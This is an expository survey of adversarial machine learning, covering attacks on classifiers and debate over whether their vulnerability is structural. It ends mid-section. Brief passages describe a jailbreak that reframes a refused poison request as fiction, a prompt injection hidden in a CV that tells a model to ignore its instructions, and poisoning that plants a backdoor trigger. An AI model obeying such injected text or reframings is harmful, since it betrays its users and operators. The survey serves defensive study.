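# Reactive and proactive security for machine-learning systems, and why some attacks are built into how models work

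## Attacks on machine-learning models and the two ways to defend against them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. An ordinary computer attack usually exploits a mistake in a program, which a programmer can correct once it is found. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so an attacker can often mislead it even when its code works as intended. Systematic research on such attacks began in 2004 with spam filters. It grew quickly after 2014, when researchers fooled image-recognising neural networks, and now covers chatbots and software agents that read email or browse the web. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes the field's standard vocabulary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which puts the number of papers from 2021 to July 2024 at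 more than 11,000.

Defenders can repair a system after each attack, or they can act before attacks come. The better choice depends partly on the kind of weakness. If an attack exploits an accident of training, a patch (a change that stops attacks defenders have already seen, such as a new filter) may be enough. Some researchers argue that many attacks exploit structural weaknesses, which follow from something the model needs in order to work. Removing such a weakness requires changing the design or giving up some function. Other researchers expect better training to remove most of the weaknesses that attacks exploit.

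### How a model learns, and where learning leaves gaps

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, describes most models as a function h_θ(x). The input x is a list of numbers, called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the count of each word in an email. θ stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the function that are set during training.

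A very simple spam filter stores a weight for each word. It adds up the weights of the words in a message, subtracts 1, and labels the message spam if the total is above zero. Suppose "lottery" has weight 3 and "winner" 2, while "meeting" has −2, "attached" −1.5 and "invoice" −1. A message containing "lottery" and "winner" scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the filter labels it spam.

A training algorithm sets these weights. It starts from arbitrary values and compares the filter's answers with the correct labels on thousands of past emails. A formula called the loss expresses the gap between answer and label as a number, which is larger for worse answers. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of emails not used in training, and put the model to use with its weights fixed.

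Any classifier divides the possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label. The border between regions is called the decision boundary. In the spam filter, it lies where the total score is zero, so a spammer whose message scores 4 has to bring the score below zero. Adding the words "meeting", "attached" and "invoice" lowers it to −0.5, and the message reaches the inbox with its sales pitch unchanged.

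To do this efficiently the spammer needs to know which changes matter most, and the gradient with respect to the input gives the answer. It is a list with one number per feature, each number being the rate at which the model's score changes as that feature changes. Together the numbers point in the direction in which the score changes fastest. For the spam filter the gradient is simply the list of weights, the same for every message. For a neural network it differs from input to input, so an attacker computes it, takes a small step, and computes it again. Training relies on the same mathematics with the roles exchanged:

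- training: θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(h_θ(x), y)
- attack: x ← x + η ∇_x L(h_θ(x), y)

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, η is a small step size, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the variable written beside it. The training algorithm changes the parameters to reduce the loss on given data, whereas the attacker leaves the parameters fixed and changes the data to increase the loss.

Papernot and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit the limits of what learning theory guarantees. The guarantees assume that a model's inputs come from the same distribution as its training data, and an attacker picks inputs that break this assumption. The guarantees also cover only the average loss, so a model can be wrong throughout the regions where ordinary data almost never fall and still score close to 100% on a test set. An attacker can deliberately choose inputs from those regions.

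### The main kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, somebody alters an input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is an adversarial example. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by two of its early researchers, report an experiment on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which sorted images into 28 kinds of object. With a faint layer of noise over a photograph of laundry detergent, the experimenters got the system to label it a cup. Biggio and Roli write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let f_k(x′) be the model's score for the correct label k on the altered image x′, and f_l(x′) its score for some other label l. An attacker who will settle for any wrong answer looks for the x′ that maximises

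max_{l≠k} f_l(x′) − f_k(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The first expression is the lead of the highest-scoring wrong label over the right one. The condition keeps the distance d between the original and altered images within the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. The iCub experimenters specifically wanted the label "cup", so they maximised its lead over all the others.

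Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds chosen examples to the data the model learns from. For example, a spammer can make a filter throw away legitimate mail by getting enough messages full of ordinary business words into its training set, labelled as spam. An attacker can also use poisoning to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger in the input switches on. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with a road-sign classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries the trigger. Because the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor.

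Other attackers try to get information out of the model. In model extraction, a rival firm might send many pictures to a paid image classifier, record the answers, and train its own model on the pairs. Attackers can also use a model's answers to learn about its training data. In membership inference, they work out whether a particular record was in the training set. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who works out that a neighbour's record was used also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

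Large language models, which generate text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, are open to two further attacks. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused instructions for making a poison might ask for them again as a scene in a crime novel. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source, other than the user, that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line, which the recruiter may never see, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

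### Threat models and adaptive attacks

A claim that a model is secure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want to cause a particular wrong answer, make the system too unreliable to use, or obtain private information. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the model including its training data, from black-box attackers, who may only be able to submit inputs and see answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Keeping the model secret offers limited protection. Biggio and Roli describe how an attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, use its gradients to create adversarial examples, and try them on the real target, where many of them also work.

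The changes an attacker can make depend on the application. A malware writer may add code that never runs, but cannot delete the code that does the harm. For images, researchers usually express the limit as the budget ε. They report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the budget, or the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring accuracy over a range of budgets, because a model that is more accurate than another on unaltered inputs may become the less accurate of the two as ε grows.

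An attack that doesn't suit a model can make the model look more secure than it is, as happened with a detector for malicious PDF files that the researchers Šrndić and Laskov built and tried to evade in 2013. Against a nonlinear version, one whose score is more than a weighted sum of features, their most aggressive attack succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files. They supposed that the nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert. Biggio, Roli and their collaborators noticed that the attack suited linear classifiers, so they designed one for nonlinear classifiers. Their attack followed the gradient, and it evaded both neural networks and support vector machines, the type of classifier in the PDF detector. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

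Researchers now call an attack adaptive if its designer knows the defence and tailors the attack to it. A defence tested only against attacks that predate it has not been tested well.

### Reacting to attacks and acting before them

Biggio and Roli use the history of spam to explain reactive and proactive security. Early filters applied rules to a message's text or classified its words. Spammers responded by misspelling words that counted against them and adding words common in legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the whole message in an attached image, which text filters could not read. Image spam arrived in large volumes in 2006 and 2007, and defenders responded with digital signatures of known spam images and software that extracted text from suspicious ones. Spammers then added random noise to the images, making them look much like the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to block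 spam bots. Defenders trained new classifiers on the images' visual features. Image spam has since declined, though spammers have kept inventing other tricks.

In reactive security, the attacker studies the defence and crafts an attack to get past it, then the designer studies that attack and builds a countermeasure. The first victims of every new attack therefore have no protection. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes this cycle as never-ending. In proactive security, by Biggio and Roli's account, the designer runs the cycle before the system's release. The designer writes down a threat model, simulates the attacks it implies, devises countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the process on the improved design. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved that reactive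 security can compete with proactive security if the defender learns from all past attacks, though many security researchers assume the proactive approach is better.

According to *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018), proactive security increases the time and effort an attacker needs to degrade the system, while reactive security reduces the time defenders need to detect the attack and repair the damage. In a vault, thicker walls and better locks are proactive measures, and cameras and alarms are reactive ones. Sethi and colleagues argue that the two aims can conflict. A classifier that accepts only a narrow range of inputs as legitimate is hard to evade, but attackers who succeed must imitate legitimate inputs so closely that defenders can barely tell the two apart, which makes the model harder to retrain.

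The word "proactive" also covers two different activities. A designer can rehearse attacks against a system and fix the weaknesses found, or can redesign the system so that a whole class of attack cannot succeed or can do only limited harm. The second activity is structural defence. Rehearsal covers only the attacks the designer thinks of, and often just produces a patch sooner. The proactive cycle in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) is mainly rehearsal. It delays each step of the reactive race, because attackers need more time and skill to find a hole, but the design of secure classifiers "remains a distinct open problem".

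### Two precedents from ordinary software

Programmers have tried patching, rehearsal and redesign on the same defect, the buffer overflow. A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for data, such as 64 characters for a name. C and C++ do not by themselves stop the program from writing a longer name into adjacent memory. An attacker who sends a suitably long name can corrupt other data or make the computer run the attacker's instructions.

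Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) divides the response to this and related memory errors into four generations. At first, companies patched each flaw after it was discovered. Then they added protections that make flaws harder to exploit, such as the stack canary, a known value beside the buffer that reveals an overflow if it changes. Next came tools for finding flaws before attackers do, including fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. The fourth generation consists of memory-safe languages such as Rust, whose rules prevent these errors. Google also calls the second and third generations proactive, although neither removed the cause of the errors.

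Around 2019, the developers of Google's Android began to favour memory-safe languages for new code, leaving most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports a share below 20% and estimates 0.2 memory flaws per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw in some five million lines, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the gap is very large. The team caught that flaw before release, and Android's memory allocator, an older kind of protection, would have made it impossible to exploit, so the older defences were still useful alongside the structural one. The *Secure by Design Alert* on buffer overflows, from the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, likewise recommends canaries, testing tools and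 fuzzing alongside a gradual move to memory-safe languages, because rewriting old software takes so much work.

SQL injection has a neater remedy. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. A carelessly written website pastes a visitor's words directly into a command, such as one that looks up a customer by name. If the visitor types a name followed by a fragment of SQL, the database may run the fragment and reveal or delete its records. Many developers tried to filter out dangerous input. CISA and FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) calls such filtering brittle and often easy to bypass. It recommends parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's words separately. The database treats whatever goes into the blank as data, even if it looks like a command.

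MySQL, a widely used database, has offered this since 2004. Even so, SQL injection ranked second in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, an annual list from the US non-profit MITRE. A structural defence protects only the programs whose developers adopt it.

Both remedies depended on engineers being able to state exactly what must never happen (a write outside the buffer, a visitor's text running as a command) and build that prohibition into the tools. This may not be possible in machine learning. Nobody can write a comparable rule for when an array of pixels is a cup, so people train a model to recognize one. The rule against prompt injection is easy to state, but David C argues that current language models have no boundary between instructions and data where developers could enforce it.

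### Three meanings of "built in"

People who call a weakness built in may mean that a theorem shows that any model performing a certain task must remain open to a certain attack, however its developers train it. Vassilev and colleagues note that theorems setting limits on widely used defences have begun to appear. Papernot and colleagues offer one on the conflict between accuracy and resistance to manipulation when a model learns from limited data, and they describe such tensions as "possibly unavoidable". Developers cannot get around such a limit where the theorem's assumptions hold, but a theorem that assumes scarce data or a very generous perturbation budget may have little relevance to a given system in use.

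A more modest claim is that the weakness comes from present architectures and training. Buffer overflows were built into C in roughly this sense. C left every bounds check to the programmer, so large C programs kept having overflows, and a language with different rules largely ended them. David C's argument about language models is similar, because it concerns how current models process a prompt as one sequence of tokens. If the argument is right, more training on examples of injection will not create the missing boundary between instructions and data, though a different architecture might.

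The weakest claim is only that the vulnerability has persisted so far, since attackers have got past most of the many remedies defenders have proposed. Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptographic methods have, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. A missing proof does not show that a system is unsafe, and one good idea can end a long run of failures. Those failures are still evidence, and they count for more when many independent teams have tried and failed than when one team has, as with the PDF detector that seemed secure until somebody wrote the right attack.

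How defenders can respond to a weakness depends on why it exists. If it provably affects every model, they can only limit the harm or give up the function. If it comes from current architectures, they have a reason to look for new ones. If no one has fixed it yet, a company that must release a product this year should plan for the attack to succeed, but researchers have no reason to stop looking for a fix.

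## The case that classifiers are vulnerable because of how they are built

The same adversarial example can often mislead image classifiers that have different architectures and were trained on different parts of the data, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Classifiers would rarely share these errors if the errors came from chance in training, so researchers have looked for a common cause. Some proposed causes would affect any classifier, and others only the kinds people train now.

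### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, behaving much like the weighted sum in the spam filter. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity, or overfitting, in which a model memorises quirks of its training data.

Suppose a linear model takes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and each of its 10,000 weights is either 0.02 or −0.02. An attacker can change the brightness of every pixel by 0.01, which is between two and three of the 255 steps in which digital images usually store brightness. The attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the rest. Each change adds 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the score, and together they add 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0. An image that scored −1 now scores +1 and gets the other label.

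Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. In general, with n inputs, weights of average size m and a change of ε to each input, changes aligned with the weights shift the score by εmn, and random changes shift it by about εm√n. The attacker's shift is therefore about √n times larger than the random one, which is 100 times here and would be 10 times for an image of 100 pixels.

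The argument assumes that the weights keep their size as inputs are added. If every weight shrank in inverse proportion to the number of inputs, the aligned shift would be the same for an image of any size. So a linear model with many inputs can be fragile, but whether a given one is depends on the weights that training produces.

For a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, in a single step:

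x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L)

They tried this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25, the error rate of a linear model that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that sorted all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but the researchers point out that people can still read the digits. On GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, they changed the label of an image with ε = 0.007, about the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. They also trained digit networks on images with random noise, but attacks of the same size still caused errors 86% to 90% of the time. This result is consistent with the arithmetic, since random noise hardly ever lines up with the weights.

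Neural networks can represent nonlinear functions, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that their weakness has the same source as that of linear models. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because gradient descent trains them easily. The researchers also point out that a network with enough units can represent nearly any function, including one that resists small changes to its input. However, nothing in ordinary training pushes the network towards such a function. This argument supports "built in" in the middle sense, a weakness of present architectures and training. The researchers hoped that better optimisation methods might one day make less linear models practical.

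A direct test has gone against the strict version of the linear explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within each small region of possible inputs, but their slope changes at the region's border. The strict version requires an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that a path in the attack direction crosses more borders than a path in a random direction. A looser version may survive, because small effects can still add up across many regions if the slope keeps pointing roughly the same way. Whether it does depends on how training shapes the network, so the looser version doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone.

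### Features that predict well but break easily

Even if small effects add up, that does not explain why the weights line up with patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that those patterns do predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that separates dogs from cats equally well.

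They use "feature" for any number that a model can compute from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst change within the budget:

- useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0
- robust: E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

E stands for the average over the data and δ for the attacker's change. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 for dogs (+1) and −0.3 for cats (−1), which makes it useful for telling them apart. If an attacker can shift it by 0.5, the worst-case average is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so under attack it points to the wrong animal. It is therefore a useful, non-robust feature, and ordinary training will use it as it uses anything else that lowers the loss.

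To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a model on them alone. They began with a standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a target class, altered the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting labels look wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. They trained a new model on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

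The researchers chose the target class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, which, for instance, assigned every dog to the class "cat". The fixed rule is the harder test because what a person sees in the image consistently points to the wrong label, so a model that learned the visible content would do worse than guessing. The researchers repeated both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

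| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new models must have learned something from the perturbations that holds for real photographs. This also explains why an attack can work on several models, since models trained on similar data pick up similar fragile features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, the original attacks most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

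The perturbations might have carried faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple linear model on robust features only. The model reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, well above chance, so part of the success with random labels comes from leakage. With the fixed relabelling it reached 6.81%, below chance, which makes the lower figure of 43.7% the better evidence.

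Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that fragile features are not the only source of attacks. He searched for perturbations that would fool one network without changing the answers of ten others trained from different random starting points. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for ordinary attacks. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the trained network classified 2.5% of real photographs correctly. The perturbations contained no useful features and exploited flaws specific to one model. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all attacks come from features, and that fixing these flaws would leave the features in place.

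In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment, getting 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for the fixed rule, and then estimated how much each source contributes. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the same change affected the answers of four others trained in the same way. If it had little effect on the others, they counted the attack as a bug of that one network. At their middle threshold, bugs made up 51.4% of successful attacks when each pixel could move by 1/255, and 0.1% at 8/255, a common budget in this research. These shares describe attacks found by ordinary gradient search. Nakkiran found many bugs at 8/255 by looking for them, so an attacker who loses access to one source can still use the other.

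Crawford and colleagues also tried to remove the bugs with a training method that favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights are disturbed. At a budget of 1/255, the share of bugs fell from 51.4% to 9.2%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the smallest change that altered the predictive features stayed at about 0.013 per pixel, and at 3/255 the network classified only 7.5% of images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues predicted this pattern. Adversarial training, which shows the model fresh attacks throughout its training, raised the smallest change to about 0.051 but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.1% to 87.8%. The weakness is structural because the model seems to need some of the fragile features to reach the higher accuracy.

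Other work questions whether the fragile features are properties of the data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, extracted robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and gave them to models that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image or removing noise. In the worst case, robust features preserved 79% of the accuracy that the same methods achieved on ordinary images, and non-robust features preserved 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. If so, changing the training task might help more than cleaning the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some fragile features are small parts of meaningful patterns, while others are artefacts of the dataset. Better data collection could remove the artefacts, but a model that ignored fragments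 of a dog's ear would probably lose some of its ability to recognise ears.

A related experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They built a "robust" training set containing only the features that an adversarially trained model used, and found that ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust classifier. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, this classifier kept 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained model kept 61.6%. Filtering the data is evidently not enough, because ordinary training on the filtered images still produced a classifier that relied on fragile features. Like the argument from linearity, this experiment supports the claim that the weakness comes from present training. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a simple problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training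 does not produce it.

### What high-dimensional geometry implies

The boldest claim is that no classifier could be safe, however anybody trained it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem of this kind for data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. An ordinary globe is the case n = 3. Take a class c to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the surface, and draw a point at random from that class. With probability at least

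1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

the classifier either gets the point wrong already, or gives a different answer somewhere within distance ε of it, measured along the surface. V_c says how tightly the class is packed. It is the highest density of the class anywhere on the sphere, divided by the density it would have if it were spread evenly over the whole surface.

The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for spheres. The area outside the region for class c covers at least half of the sphere. If we enlarge that area to include every point within ε of it, the inequality guarantees that it is at least as large as a half-sphere enlarged in the same way. In high dimensions, an enlarged half-sphere covers nearly the whole sphere, so only a small remainder is safe from attack. The probability that a point from class c falls in that remainder is at most V_c times the remainder's share of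 the surface, which gives the formula.

Take a class spread evenly over half of the sphere, so that V_c = 2, and let ε = 0.1. On a globe with the boundary at the equator, this distance is a little under six degrees of latitude, and about 10% of the northern hemisphere lies that close to the equator. For n = 3 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. For n = 101 it guarantees that at least 24% of the points are misclassified or open to attack, and for n = 1,001 at least 99.2%. The guarantee grows stronger because in high dimensions almost all of a large region lies close to its border. The calculation assumes only one thing about the classifier, that its region for the class covers at most half of the surface.

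The guarantee weakens, however, if a class fills only a small part of the sphere, because V_c is then large. With n = 1,001 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee disappears once V_c passes about 237, which happens when the class is spread over less than 1/237 of the surface. This is a mild restriction in high dimensions, where volumes shrink very fast. Shortening each side of a 1,001-dimensional box by just over half of one per cent reduces its volume by a factor of 237. Photographs are far more restricted than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static.

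Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what this implies. They built an example on the same sphere in which one class is packed so densely around a single point that V_c is infinite. The theorem then says nothing, and a flat cut around the packed class makes a robust classifier. They also proved two general results:

- If some classifier errs on at most a share δ of the data under attacks of size ε, at least one class must have all but δ of its probability inside a volume of at most C · exp(−nε), where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class.
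- If every class is packed into its own region, and the regions stay almost entirely apart after a margin of 2ε is added around them, a robust classifier exists.

Concentration of the data is thus necessary for robustness, and concentration with separation is sufficient. The second result shows only that a robust classifier exists. It gives no general method for finding one, which might be computationally hard.

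Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether real images meet these conditions in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. Any imperfect classifier makes mistakes on some set of images, and an attacker succeeds whenever an image lies within ε of that set. They searched for a set of mistakes of realistic size with as few other images near it as possible. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, they found one that covered 14.22% of the images and grew to only 29.21% when they added every image within ε. A leading adversarially trained model of the time misclassified 12.70% of unaltered images and 52.96% under attack. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the figures under attack were much closer, at 8.28% for the set and 10.70% for the model. Geometry alone therefore cannot explain the CIFAR-10 model's high error rate under attack. However, nobody has shown that a learning algorithm could produce a classifier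 whose mistakes form such a set, so the gap of nearly 24 points on CIFAR-10 may overstate the room for improvement.

Shafahi and colleagues had already cast doubt on the idea that high dimension is itself to blame. They enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of pixels, but they proved that the distance needed to fool every classifier only doubles, as does the overall size of the image measured in the same way. The best achievable robustness therefore stays the same relative to the size of the image. Yet ordinary classifiers trained on the enlarged digits were much easier to attack than those trained on the original ones, so the extra fragility came from training.

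In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues extended the comparison to real photographs in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They reduced collections of seed pictures, food pictures and AI-generated images to several resolutions. For each class, they estimated the volume of the smallest box that holds every image, on a scale where the box of all possible images has volume 1. For seed photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, the average class fitted into a volume of about e^(−80,000). With values like these, the version of the theorem that applies to images gives a negative probability, so we can't use it to conclude anything about these images.

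The attacks still became easier as resolution rose. The researchers measured the average squared change per pixel needed for attacks to succeed on 90% of images, using the most robust of 16 models at each resolution. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for AI-generated images. The total distance from the original image grew, from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food, but the number of pixels grew much faster, so each pixel had to change less.

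Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether classifiers for larger images are more fragile because of geometry, the data or the networks. A simple comparison points to the networks. A classifier for large images could first average blocks of pixels to make a small image and then apply the small-image classifier. An attacker would need about as much distortion per pixel to fool this combined classifier as to fool the small-image one. Classifiers for larger images therefore need not be more fragile in this sense, although averaging would lose detail and probably some accuracy. The networks became more fragile because they used the extra detail.

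The geometric theorems are correct as mathematics, and they are the only argument so far that the vulnerability is "built in" in the strongest sense. Their conclusion holds for data spread widely over the space of possible inputs, but the measurements suggest that images are not spread that way. Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, argues that because each result of this sort depends on assumptions, a designer can try to build a system that breaks one of them, for example by reducing the number of dimensions the network effectively uses.

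### How large a smooth model must be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs if it is to fit its training data and also be smooth. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in the model's output per unit of change in its input. A model with a small L cannot change its answer abruptly. They assumed that the labels contain some noise, that the inputs have a length of about 1, and that the data obey an isoperimetric property like the one behind the sphere theorem. A model that fits the training labels more closely than the noise warrants must then have, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

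L ≥ √(nd/p)

where n is now the number of training examples, d the number of dimensions and p the number of parameters.

In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all typical points, so the chance that a given smooth function matches n noisy labels is tiny, roughly exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the bound.

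A dataset about the size of CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,000 inputs each, has nd = 150 million. A model with 1.5 million parameters must then have L of at least about √100 = 10, so somewhere a change of 0.1 in the input can move the output by 1. With 150 million parameters, the bound falls to about 1. A model can memorise 50,000 labels using on the order of 50,000 parameters, but it needs roughly d times as many to do so smoothly.

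Under this bound, the weakness is built into small models but not large ones. The bound covers every training method, but it only allows a large model to be smooth and doesn't guarantee it. It also concerns the steepest point of the function, which may be far from any real image, so a model can be smooth near real photographs and still have a large L. The bound applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels. Developers can avoid fitting the noise by stopping training earlier, but they risk losing some accuracy on rare examples.

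### What gradient descent prefers

The theorem of Pal and colleagues and the counting argument both leave room for robust classifiers, but training may not find them, as Nakkiran shows with a small example. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple linear rule withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard image network on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. Memorising the wrong labels made it fragile because it had to bend its decision boundary around individual examples.

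Classifiers can be vulnerable even when their training labels are all correct. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied networks with one hidden layer and training examples nearly at right angles to one another, as random points in high dimensions usually are. They proved that training can settle on a network that small changes to the input can fool, even when a robust network fits the same examples. The cause is the implicit bias of gradient descent, a known tendency to move towards networks that separate the classes with the smallest weights.

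A simplified case shows how large the gap can be. Suppose there are 2,500 examples, all at right angles to one another. Each has 10,000 inputs of +1 or −1, and so has length 100. One solution gives every example its own neuron, which is active only when the input is close to that example. This network withstands any change shorter than 50. Another solution uses a single list of weights, the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. It also classifies every example correctly, with far smaller weights overall, but a change of length 2 along that list of weights, or 0.02 per input if spread evenly, brings any example to the decision boundary. Training is biased toward solutions with small weights, like the second, and these depend on many small contributions that an attacker can reverse all at once. The linear argument therefore applies here too, and this bias explains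 why the weights take the form they do.

The proof does not carry over directly to trained image networks, which are deeper and have less tidy data. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić proved a more general negative result. As Higham summarises it, any way of training a network with a fixed architecture must allow for cases of either inaccuracy or instability, even though, as their paper's title states, stable networks exist. An architecture chosen to suit the problem might avoid this. These results make the strongest case for "built in" in the middle sense, because they show that ordinary training produces a fragile network even when a robust one is available.

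### Features that share neurons

A more recent proposal traces the vulnerability to how networks store what they learn. A network that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons can represent each concept as a pattern across several neurons, so that every neuron takes part in several concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and it causes concepts to interfere with one another. If two neurons hold five concepts as evenly spaced directions in a plane, each direction is 72 degrees from its neighbours, and a full signal for one concept registers as about 0.31 of a signal for the concept next to it. An attacker could nudge many concepts slightly, so that their interference adds up to a strong false signal for another.

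Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition, in which features share neurons, may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In small models built for the study, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. The evidence for real networks therefore shows that superposition and robustness are connected, but not that superposition causes the fragility, since adversarial training could affect both separately.

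Two pieces of research seem at first to undercut the proposal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most individual neurons can be understood, and estimates that roughly 90% of those in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If neurons mix concepts less than most researchers had assumed, an attacker has less interference to exploit.

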